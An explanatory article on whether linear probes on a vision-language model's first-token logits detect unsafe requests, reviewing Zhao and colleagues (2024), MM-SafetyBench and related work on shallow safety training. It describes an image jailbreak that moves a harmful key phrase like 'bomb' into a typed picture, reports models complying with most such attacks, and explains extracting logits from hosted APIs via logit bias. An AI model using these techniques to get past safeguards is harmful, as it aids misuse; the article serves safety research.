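# What a multimodal model's first-token probabilities reveal about unsafe requests

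## How a vision-language model produces its first word

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images as input. A user supplies a photograph and a question about it, and the model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. Before writing the first piece, the model scores each of the tens of thousands of pieces that could begin the answer, but the user sees only the one selected.

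Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, reported that a simple classifier trained on the full list of scores could separate unsafe requests, including many that the model went on to answer, from safe ones. Researchers train the classifier separately from the model, on examples they have labelled themselves, so it may pick up a difference that the model does not use or that has nothing to do with danger. Its success therefore does not show that the model recognises the danger and answers anyway.

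### From a picture and a question to a token

LLaVA is a freely available model with a design simple enough to follow from end to end. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from an image encoder, a connector and an existing language model called Vicuna. The encoder divides the picture into small square patches and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It comes from CLIP, an earlier network for matching pictures with captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a later version whose language model has about seven billion adjustable numbers. In this version, the encoder turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 vectors, according to *Visual Funnel* (2025). Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the patches form 24 rows of 24.

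These image vectors differ in length from Vicuna's word vectors, so the connector converts them into vectors Vicuna can use. Liu and colleagues used a single matrix, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced with a small two-layer network. Some models use other connectors, such as InstructBLIP's, which compresses the whole image into 32 vectors. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal version of the design.

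The software splits the question into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaVA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each with its own vector. The software then joins the image vectors and the question's vectors into one sequence, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes, and feeds it to the language model.

The language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Vicuna-7B according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer updates the vector at every position in the sequence, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the end of the input can combine the whole picture and the whole question. The model computes the first token of its answer there. A final matrix, the output layer, turns the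 last layer's hidden state at that position into a raw score, or logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Together, these scores are the first-token logits.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the list into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / t)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and t is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user controls. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to 1. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, while a high one spreads it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the vocabulary had only four tokens and the temperature were 1:

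| Possible first token | Logit, safe request | Probability | Logit, unsafe request | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 4 | 84% | 4 | 64% |
| Sure | 2 | 11% | 1 | 3% |
| I | 1 | 4% | 2 | 9% |
| Sorry | −1 | 1% | 3 | 24% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so both answers begin with "The". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the second answer would begin with "Sorry" about one time in four. With either method, the model adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs again to produce logits for the next one, repeating this until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Only the first token's logits depend solely on the user's input, because the model computes all later logits from the tokens it has already written as well.

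With greedy decoding, then, the two answers start with the same word, although the probability lists behind them clearly differ. A real list has 32,000 entries where such differences could appear. The dispute is over whether these differences track the danger of a request in real models, and what it would mean if they did.

### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only the connector, using 595,000 captioned pictures. In the second, they adjusted the connector and the language model together, using 158,000 machine-written samples consisting of conversations about a picture, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. None of these three categories was for declining dangerous requests, so any tendency to refuse in a model trained this way must come largely from its language model.

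Language models acquire that tendency through safety training. Developers train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or they adjust it towards answers that people prefer, using either a learned reward (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or pairs of better and worse answers directly (direct preference optimisation, DPO). The model should then refuse (visibly decline) dangerous requests that it would otherwise comply with. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, while the safety-trained chat version produced none.

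The chat version opened 96.1% of its answers to those instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The share of its answers that were harmful dropped to 2.1% without any safety training, presumably because ordinary text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. They also compared the two versions' token probabilities throughout harmful answers and found that these differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

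They attribute this to the usual training, which gives a model no incentive to change more than its opening words. Human demonstrators do not write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces harmful beginnings that could be penalized. If safety training mainly changes the opening words, its effects should be especially strong in the first-token logits, and a classifier that uses them might be detecting the beginnings of a refusal rather than a judgement about harm. Other training methods can have a stronger effect on later words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of training on three models and found that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

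A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request in words, and with a vision-language model, the image can contain part of the request. The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of unsafe requests that the model complies with.

Training a language model to handle images can weaken its refusals even when no one is trying to weaken them. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tracked the chat version of Llama-2-7B through image training. The attack success rate on text benchmarks rose as training went on, even with safe training data, and it reached 96.2% on benchmarks that include images. The model kept most of its other abilities, so the weaker refusals were not part of a general decline. One remedy is to include refusals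 in the image training. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, a dataset for this purpose with 2,000 training images, and reported a large improvement in safety with little loss of helpfulness.

Apart from the effects of retraining, the presence of a picture can change how a finished model responds. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) argues that image input shifts the model's hidden states in a direction that makes it treat unsafe requests as safe. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an image by attaching the same blank white one to every request and leaving the text unchanged. Its results suggest that whether an image makes a model more or less cautious depends on the model. On harmless questions that sound risky, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o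 mini's from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed.

On two open models, the blank image had the opposite effect, raising the attack success rate from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a hosted model, refused 22 points more often when the blank image was black than when it was white. Zhang and colleagues observed only the models' behaviour and could not examine the mechanism. Still, their results make it hard to treat a refusal as a reliable sign of what a model has registered about a request, because an image that carries no information can cause or prevent a refusal.

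### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on numbers from a frozen model, one whose own weights they don't change. The probe multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The inputs can be a hidden state or, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues, the first-token logits. To set the probe's weights, researchers run the model on requests labelled safe or unsafe, then use a fitting procedure to search for weights that separate the two groups.

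An example with ten requests shows how the usual measures work. Suppose a probe gives five unsafe requests scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, gives five safe ones scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and labels anything above 0.5 unsafe. It labels eight of the ten correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. A probe's attack success rate is the share of unsafe requests it labels safe. Here it is 20%, because the probe misses one of the five, the request that scored 0.35.

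The AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe request scores above a randomly chosen safe one. Five unsafe and five safe requests make 25 pairs. Each of the three highest unsafe scores is higher than all five safe scores, 0.60 is higher than four of them, and 0.35 is higher than three. The unsafe request therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5.

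Attack success rate is the easiest of these numbers to improve without improving the probe. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 reduces it to zero, but accuracy stays at 80% because a second safe request is now mislabeled. At a threshold of 0.05, the probe labels every request unsafe, so the attack success rate is still zero but accuracy falls to 50%. The AUC is 0.88 regardless of the threshold. Zhao and colleagues raise the same problem with attack success rate for models, since a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks.

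### The text-only forerunners

The idea of reading from a model's internal numbers something that its answers do not show is older than its use on images. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's representation of truth without using any labels. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one with "Yes" as the answer and one with "No", and took the hidden state for each. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and did likewise for "No", so that the probe could not succeed by detecting the word itself. Then they fitted a probe that assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

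[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities of one half each. Over ten datasets the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt. Most models stayed about as accurate, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its hidden states stayed above 82%. This shows a gap between output and internal state more clearly than the averages do, though only in one model.

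In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three language models passages with questions that the passages could not answer. The models often answered anyway. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe on 800 examples to detect unanswerable questions from the last-layer hidden state of the first generated token. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if the probe catches most unanswerable questions and raises few false alarms. On questions from Google users, Flan-T5's own answers scored 5.7, while the probe scored 86.1. With ordinary prompts, all the probes scored above 75. They did worse on datasets they weren't trained on but stayed well above a baseline.

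They also tested whether the model uses the information that the probe finds, because a high probe score doesn't show this. In Flan-UL2, another of the models, they removed the component of the first token's hidden state that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's score for holding back from unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the component seems to influence behaviour. The removal also affected answerable questions, where the share of exact answers fell from 87.1% to 82.0%.

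In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a language model before safety training. They took 360 snapshots of it during its initial training on text and fitted probes at all 32 layers of each, using the hidden state at the last token of a given sentence (not of an answer). The probes tested five properties, including toxicity, truthfulness and privacy. Early in training, they could already separate the sentences fairly well, especially at the middle layers. A model can evidently carry information about toxic language long before it is taught to refuse. But a probe can learn surface features just as readily. For one of the five properties, "robustness", it only had to detect whether 5% of the letters in a sentence had changed case.

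*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) studies text models by taking the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and inserting them partway through an answer. It reports that the hidden states at these markers separate harmful from harmless text far better than the hidden states at the answer's own words.

Zhao and colleagues cite Slobodkin and Qian as the nearest precedents, but say they reached the idea independently. Their work adds images and trains the main probe on the logits instead of the hidden states. Using the logits requires less access to the model's internals, but limits the probe to information that remains after the output layer.

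## What information the first-token logits can hold

In a model the size of Vicuna-7B, the output layer turns a hidden state of about 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits. The logits cannot contain information that the hidden state lacks, because the model computes them all from that state. They also keep nearly all of the hidden state's information. A probe on the first-token logits is therefore effectively a probe on the last hidden state, and its success is evidence about that state.

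### Why a probe on logits is a probe on the hidden state

The output layer is a matrix, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Before applying it, the model rescales the last layer's hidden state at the final position of the prompt to a standard size. If h is the rescaled state, the list of logits is

ℓ = Wh

Each token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and the token's row of W supplies the weights. A linear probe then takes a weighted sum of the logits, using a list w of 32,000 weights. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum of the original numbers:

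wᵀℓ = wᵀWh = (Wᵀw)ᵀh

A probe with weights w on the logits gives every request the same score as a probe with the 4,096 weights Wᵀw on h, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W (its rows and columns swapped). With the same threshold, the two probes also misclassify the same requests.

The converse also holds if the columns of W are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A probe on h with weights u then gives the same scores as a probe on the logits with weights w = W(WᵀW)⁻¹u.

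Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) explain in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that if a model has a vocabulary of v tokens and a hidden state of d numbers, its logits always lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the space of all lists of v numbers, just as the points on a flat sheet of paper occupy two dimensions however someone tilts it. They also measured how much the outputs of several models varied in each independent direction. For every model whose hidden-state size they knew, the variation dropped clearly once the number of directions reached that size. Dependent columns in W would have produced an earlier drop, so the output layers they tested seem to preserve every dimension of h.

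The rescaling before the output layer removes the overall length of the original hidden state, so a probe on the state before rescaling could use that length but a probe on the logits cannot.

The first-token logits are limited by a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the roughly 2.4 million in LLaVA's 576 image vectors alone. They can still hold a lot of information unrelated to danger. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on LLaVA's first-token logits to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the model's own answers. Finlayson and colleagues mention a technique that reconstructs a hidden prompt from a model's output probabilities. If the output can reveal the subject of a picture and the wording of a prompt, a probe has many ways to separate two groups of requests without using any information about harm.

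### A worked example

A model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the temperature is 1, a safe request produces the hidden state (2, 0), and an unsafe one produces (2, 1). The logit of "I" for the unsafe request is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the other logits are calculated the same way.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, safe request | Probability | Logit, unsafe request | Probability |
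|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.865 | 6 | 0.831 |
| Sure | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.117 | 4 | 0.112 |
| I | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.016 | 3 | 0.041 |
| Sorry | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.015 |

With greedy decoding, both answers begin with "The". Even with sampling, "Sorry" would begin the answer to the unsafe request only about once in 66 attempts. Yet a probe with a weight of 1 on the logit of "Sorry" and 0 on the rest gives the requests scores of 0 and 2, so a threshold of 1 separates them. The equivalent weights on the hidden state, Wᵀw, are (0, 2), so the score is twice the second number in h.

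The weights on individual tokens are a poor guide to what a probe has found, because different weights can produce identical scores. This probe's only weight is on "Sorry", but that doesn't show that it detects the start of a refusal. The row for "Sorry" equals twice the row for "I" minus the row for "Sure", and the three logits are related in the same way. A probe with a weight of 2 on "I", −1 on "Sure" and 0 on "Sorry" therefore gives the same scores as this one for every possible hidden state. In a model with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden dimensions, there are 27,904 independent ways to change a probe's weights without changing any score.

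The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the second number in h tracks danger or something else that happens to accompany the unsafe requests, such as a dark picture.

### How equivalent probes come to differ

The procedures that fit a probe's weights can treat equivalent inputs differently. Most of them penalise large weights, which is called regularisation. In the example, raising the first number in h by 1 changes the four logits by 3, 2, 1 and 0, while raising the second by 1 changes them by 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first change is larger overall, so a probe on the logits can respond to it with smaller weights than it needs for the second.

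If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, a probe on h with weights u has a penalty of uᵀu, while the equivalent probe on the logits with the smallest penalty has uᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹u. In the example, a weight of 1 on either number in h gives a penalty of 1 when the probe uses h directly. When the probe uses the logits, the same weight gives a penalty of 5/69 on the first number and 14/69 on the second, nearly three times as much. Fitting on logits thus favours directions that the output layer amplifies. This helps when the useful signal lies in those directions, but here it doesn't, because only the second number separates the requests. Rescaling the inputs before fitting can similarly change which directions the fit favours.

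Such effects matter most when training data are scarce. Zhao and colleagues fitted their jailbreak probe to 1,220 examples, far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in h. With so few examples, many sets of weights will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, and the penalty largely determines which set the procedure selects. Two probes that could have been identical may therefore perform differently on new requests.

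### Why log-probabilities work and plain probabilities do not

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the first token's probabilities and on the logarithms of those probabilities. On all three of their main tasks, the log-probabilities gave results very close to those from the logits at different temperatures, while the plain probabilities did significantly worse. The softmax formula accounts for this. Taking its logarithm, with ℓᵢ for the logit of token i, gives

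log pᵢ = ℓᵢ / t − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ / t)

The last term is the same for every token, so log-probabilities are the logits divided by the temperature and shifted by a common amount. Rescaling a probe's weights can compensate for the division, and the shift cancels whenever the weights add up to zero. In the example, the weights 2, −3, 0 and 1 (on "The", "Sure", "I" and "Sorry") add up to zero, and they give the same scores, 0 and 2, on the logits and the log-probabilities.

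Finlayson and colleagues use a transformation that undoes the softmax as far as possible. It subtracts the average log-probability from each entry,

clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (1/v) Σₖ log pₖ

and so recovers the logits up to a common constant. Losing the constant would matter only if some change in h raised all the logits by exactly the same amount. With 4,096 numbers controlling 32,000 logits, such a change is unlikely to exist. The log-probabilities then determine h as fully as the logits do, and any small difference in a probe's results comes from the fitting.

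Plain probabilities contain the same information too, but a linear probe can't take their logarithms because it can only multiply and add. From the safe request to the unsafe one in the example, the logit of "Sorry" rises by 2 and its log-probability by 1.96, but its probability rises by only 0.013. A probe would need to give the probability a weight of about 150 to match the effect of giving the logit a weight of 1, and regularisation discourages such large weights.

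Lower temperatures make the problem worse. At a temperature of 0.5, the difference in the probability of "Sorry" shrinks to about 0.0003, while the difference in its log-probability grows to about 4. In a real vocabulary, most of the 32,000 probabilities are close to zero, so a linear probe on them has to depend mainly on the few most likely tokens, which may be the least informative. In the example, the probability of "The" falls by 4% from the safe request to the unsafe one, while that of "Sorry" rises sevenfold.

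### Why the logits seemed to beat the hidden states

Zhao and colleagues found that probes on the first-token logits outperformed probes on hidden states from the last few layers, which appears to contradict the equivalence. If the logits are only a linear function of the last hidden state, any such advantage should come from how the probes were fitted.

Probes on the hidden states did slightly worse than probes on the logits because the two came from different positions. Zhao and colleagues took the logits at the end of the prompt but extracted the hidden states one position later, after the model had generated the first token. At that position, the model's input includes a word of its own answer, and the output layer produces the logits for the second token. Probes on the logits of later tokens did gradually worse in their experiments, so probes on a hidden state from one position later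 should also do slightly worse.

A supplementary experiment instead used the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. With this change, probes on the final-layer hidden states usually performed about as well as probes on the first-token logits, as the equation predicts. Probes on middle-layer states did better, so the signal is easier to read there than at the output layer. The original comparison is not evidence that turning a hidden state into logits adds information about danger or makes it clearer.

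### What commercial interfaces return

The method of Zhao and colleagues needs only the logits, but this is a small advantage for an open model, because anyone who can run the model can also read its hidden states. A probe on h also needs only about an eighth as many weights as one on the logits. The advantage would matter more for a hosted model, which outsiders can reach only through its provider's interface (API), but an API that returned every logit would be unusual. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a study of how to extract hidden components from hosted models, includes such an API only as a "strawman" case.

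Providers that release log-probabilities typically return them for only a few of the most likely tokens. In the four-token example, an interface limited to two tokens would return "The" and "Sure" for both requests. Their log-probabilities are −0.145 and −2.145 for the safe request, and −0.185 and −2.185 for the unsafe one, so the gap is 2 in each case. A researcher could calculate from these values that all the other tokens share 1.8% of the probability for the safe request and 5.7% for the unsafe one, but not which of those tokens had gained.

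Twenty log-probabilities are too few to determine a real model's hidden state, which contains thousands of numbers. The 20 tokens also change from request to request, so any probe that expects a fixed list will have missing inputs. For a missing token, the researcher knows only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one returned. The researcher can still compute a score that needs no trained classifier, such as the total probability of the refusal words among the returned tokens.

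Some interfaces let developers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, and Finlayson and colleagues showed how to use this to recover the full list. Suppose a developer adds 10 to the logit of "Sorry" for the unsafe request, raising it from 2 to 12, while "The" stays at 6. The interface now returns both tokens, and the log-probability of "Sorry" is 6 higher than that of "The". Subtracting the added 10 gives the true gap, −4. Repeating this with other tokens fills in the rest of the list.

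Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering the full list for one prompt takes 25,000 calls when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the interface returns five at a time. The low-dimensional structure of the output reduces this number considerably. A researcher who already has the full lists for d suitable prompts, where d is the size of the hidden state, can reconstruct each new list from about d of its entries. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 800 calls. The method fails if the provider leaves the bias out of the reported log-probabilities or reports none at all.

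The newest hosted models offer less access than some of their predecessors. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists a maximum of 20 log-probabilities per position, and support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities from GPT-6 models only with reasoning switched off. Reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, or GPT-6.1 Sol, so log-probabilities are unavailable for the last two.

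Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists each log-probability setting as "Ignored" and the corresponding response field as always empty.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Developers could see them for the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), with a maximum of 20 according to the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building on language models. Google then appears to have withdrawn the feature from newer models. A user on Google's developer forum reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail, with an error message that the model did not support log-probabilities (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*).

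A developer on the same forum asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate change (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Someone replied that the models were working as intended and that the 3.X versions no longer return log-probabilities, though a forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but someone in the earlier thread had lost them on version 2.5 as well.

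Reasoning models would complicate the method even with full access, because they write intermediate text before the visible answer. The logits for the answer's first token therefore depend on that text as well as the user's input. To measure what Zhao and colleagues measured, a researcher would need the logits for the first token of the reasoning.

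## The 2024 study that tested first-token logits

Zhao and colleagues presented the study at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. They used open models, so they could read every first-token logit instead of relying on what a provider's interface returns. The seven models in the main experiment all date from 2023, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

### Seven models and three kinds of prompt

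Two of the seven models are the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. The others are InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, LLaMA-Adapter, MMGPT and MiniGPT4. A supplement adds larger models and one with a different architecture.

The researchers put each request to a model in three forms. The plain question contained only the request. The question with a hint added an instruction to reply "I cannot help you with that" if carrying out the request could have harmful or illegal results. The direct question quoted the request, asked only whether carrying it out could cause harm or break the law, and told the model to reply "Yes" or "No".

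For each form, Zhao and colleagues recorded the first-token logits and fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that turns its weighted sum into a probability:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀℓ + b)))

Here ℓ is the list of logits, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The probability exceeds one half when wᵀℓ + b is positive, and the probe then labels the request unsafe.

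The researchers compared these labels with the model's own replies, which they scored differently for each form of question. For plain questions, GPT-4 judged whether the model had complied. For questions with a hint, a refusal counted only if the reply opened with the prescribed sentence, so a model that refused in different wording looked more compliant than it was. For direct questions, they checked whether the reply began with "No" and calculated the AUC from the probability of "No" as the first token. They obtained that probability from the same logits as the probe's score, but without fitting any weights.

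### Where the unsafe and safe requests came from

The study took its 1,680 unsafe requests from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one behind LLaVA). The requests cover 13 scenarios, such as fraud, hate speech and malware, drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Llama-2.

They built it in four steps. First, GPT-4 wrote questions that it should decline under OpenAI's policy, and the team discarded duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely. Next, they extracted the key phrase from each question. They then turned the phrase into an image, which was a generated picture of the thing, the phrase itself in black type on white, or the picture with the typed phrase underneath. Finally, they replaced the key phrase in the question with a reference to the image. A request for instructions to make a bomb now asks how to make "this product",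 and the word "bomb" appears only in the image.

The disguise works well on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which complied with 5.25% of the illegal-activity questions when they came as text alone, but with 77.32% when they came with a picture and a typed phrase. The jailbreak example that Zhao and colleagues print has this combined format.

A probe also needs safe examples, and MM-SafetyBench has none. Zhao and colleagues therefore generated 1,800 safe questions, requesting 50 at a time about a given scenario, and put them through the same pipeline. The safe and unsafe requests then shared a format, so a probe could not tell them apart merely by detecting typed words in an image. However, each safe question was newly generated on a broad theme rather than made by removing the dangerous element from an unsafe question, so the two sets could still differ in wording, tone and the look of the pictures.

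The researchers trained the probe on 130 unsafe requests, 90 of the new safe ones and 1,000 ordinary examples. If they kept all the other requests for testing, the test set had 1,550 unsafe and 1,710 safe requests. The published results support these counts. On the direct question, four models had an attack success rate of zero because none of their replies to unsafe requests began with "No". Their accuracy was 47.55%, which is what labelling all 3,260 requests unsafe would give.

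### Results on plain questions

When LLaVA-1.5-7B received the plain questions, 70.80% of the attacks succeeded. The probe on its first-token logits labelled only 7.00% of them safe. The probe's accuracy was 90.09% and its AUC was 0.9703. The other models gave similar results.

| Model | Attack success rate, model's replies | Attack success rate, probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.26% | 6.36% |
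| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.80% | 7.00% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.95% | 8.48% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 64.18% | 8.66% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 76.18% | 9.93% |
| MMGPT | 97.84% | 5.01% |
| MiniGPT4 | 85.01% | 9.76% |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the model was good at refusing. MMGPT complied with nearly everything, yet its probe missed the fewest attacks. If the probes depended on the model being close to refusing, MMGPT's would probably have done worst, unless even a very weak tendency to refuse is easy to detect in the logits.

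The two rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B also set a minimum for how often the model complied with a request that its probe flagged. The overlap is smallest if LLaVA complied with every attack that the probe missed. Even then, if both figures use the same test set,

70.80% − 7.00% = 63.80%

of all attacks were ones that the model answered and the probe flagged. They make up at least 90% of the attacks that succeeded. For MMGPT, the same subtraction gives 92.83% of all attacks.

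The other published figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B make it possible to work out how the probe treated safe requests. An accuracy of 90.09% on 3,260 requests means 323 errors. The study also reports an F1 score of 90.28%, with the safe requests as the class to be found. If c is the number of safe requests that the probe labelled correctly, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + 323) = 0.9028

and c is 1,500. The probe therefore flagged 210 of the 1,710 safe requests, or 12.3%, and missed 113 of the 1,550 unsafe ones.

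The same calculation for the model's own replies gives 1,118 unsafe requests that LLaVA answered and 4 safe ones that it declined. By these counts, the model's attack success rate is 72.1% and the probe's is 7.3%, both slightly higher than the published rates. The most likely reason is that the published rates are averages over the 13 scenarios, which vary in size. The minimum overlap also rises slightly, to 1,005 attacks, or 64.8%.

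As a filter in front of LLaVA, this probe would have cut successful attacks from 1,118 to at most 113. It would also have blocked 210 safe requests, while LLaVA alone declined 4. The probe may have blocked so many because its training set had 130 unsafe requests in MM-SafetyBench's format and only 90 safe ones.

### What counted as an attack

Many of the requests that LLaVA answered and the probe flagged were not dangerous in the ordinary sense. Three of MM-SafetyBench's scenarios are legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation. Liu and colleagues say the key phrases in these scenarios are "typically not harmful", but that a model lacks the expertise to answer safely. Two more are political lobbying and government decisions, on which they say a model should not express opinions. These five scenarios account for 708 of the 1,680 requests, or 42%.

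These five scenarios account for an even larger share of the successful attacks. In the benchmark's own test of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the combined images, between 96.73% and 100% of the attacks in each of them succeeded. The success rate averaged 55.6% across the other eight scenarios and was only 15.57% for economic harm. Multiplying each rate by the number of questions in its scenario gives about 1,223 successful attacks, of which about 698, or 57%, were requests for professional advice or about politics.

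LLaVA's language model may never have learned a rule against giving financial advice, so its compliance with such requests does not show that safety training failed. The researchers trained the probe on labels that marked these requests as unsafe, so a flag from the probe does not show that LLaVA had recognised any danger. The minimum of 63.8% is calculated correctly, but it covers both disguised requests for malware and questions about investments.

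### How the other prompts compare

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the wording of the prompt changed the model's replies much more than it changed the probe's results.

| Prompt | Attack success rate, model | Attack success rate, probe | Probe accuracy | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70.80% | 7.00% | 90.09% | 0.970 |
| Question with a hint | 36.08% | 7.94% | 88.40% | 0.958 |
| Direct question about harm | 53.89% | 8.64% | 90.67% | 0.967 |

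The hint halved LLaVA's attack success rate, but the model was still not good at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Its F1 score on safe requests was 60.05%, which implies that it also declined roughly four in ten of them. With the hint, InstructBLIP's attack success rate fell to 14.71%, but its accuracy was 49.51%, about what guessing would give. mPLUG-Owl's attack success rate was 96.13%, far above its rate on plain questions, perhaps partly because refusals in its own words did not count.

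The models did badly when asked directly whether a request was harmful. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 45.34% of the time, worse than chance. LLaVA-1.5-13B called most requests harmful whether they were or not, so its attack success rate was only 7.14%, but its accuracy was 58.71%. Four other models had an accuracy of 47.55%, the same as labelling every request unsafe. Zhao and colleagues attribute such extreme results to biased outputs and a poor ability to follow instructions.

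The contrast is sharpest between the probe and the untrained readout because both use the same logits. The probability that LLaVA-1.5-7B would begin its reply with "No" had an AUC of 0.440, slightly worse than guessing, while the probe's AUC was 0.967. The logits therefore differed clearly between the two groups of requests, but the probability of "No", the word that the question asked for, did not reflect that difference.

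The probe's accuracy varied by little more than two percentage points across the three prompts, so the difference it uses is in the logits whether or not the prompt mentions harm. This does not show whether the difference is related to harm, because the result could come from a model that judges every request for danger without being asked or from any consistent difference in the wording or the pictures.

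### Unanswerable and deceptive questions

The study repeated the experiment on two other kinds of question that a model should not simply answer. One test used VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. Some are unanswerable because the photograph does not show what the person wanted to know.

With plain questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.609, while the probe reached 0.901. The probe's accuracy was 83.31%, about 15 percentage points higher than a classifier would get by calling every question answerable, since only about 32% of the test questions were unanswerable.

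The other test used deceptive questions, which presuppose something false about the picture. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAD-Bench, a benchmark of such questions. In one of its examples, LLaVA-1.5 correctly replied that a picture contained no cat when asked whether there was one, but described a cat when asked what colour the cat was.

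The current version of MAD-Bench has 1,000 questions, of which 778 mention an object that is not in the picture. The rest get a number, an attribute, the setting or written text wrong. GPT-4o wrote the questions and people checked them. Zhao and colleagues used their own reconstruction of an earlier version and added ordinary questions generated from picture captions.

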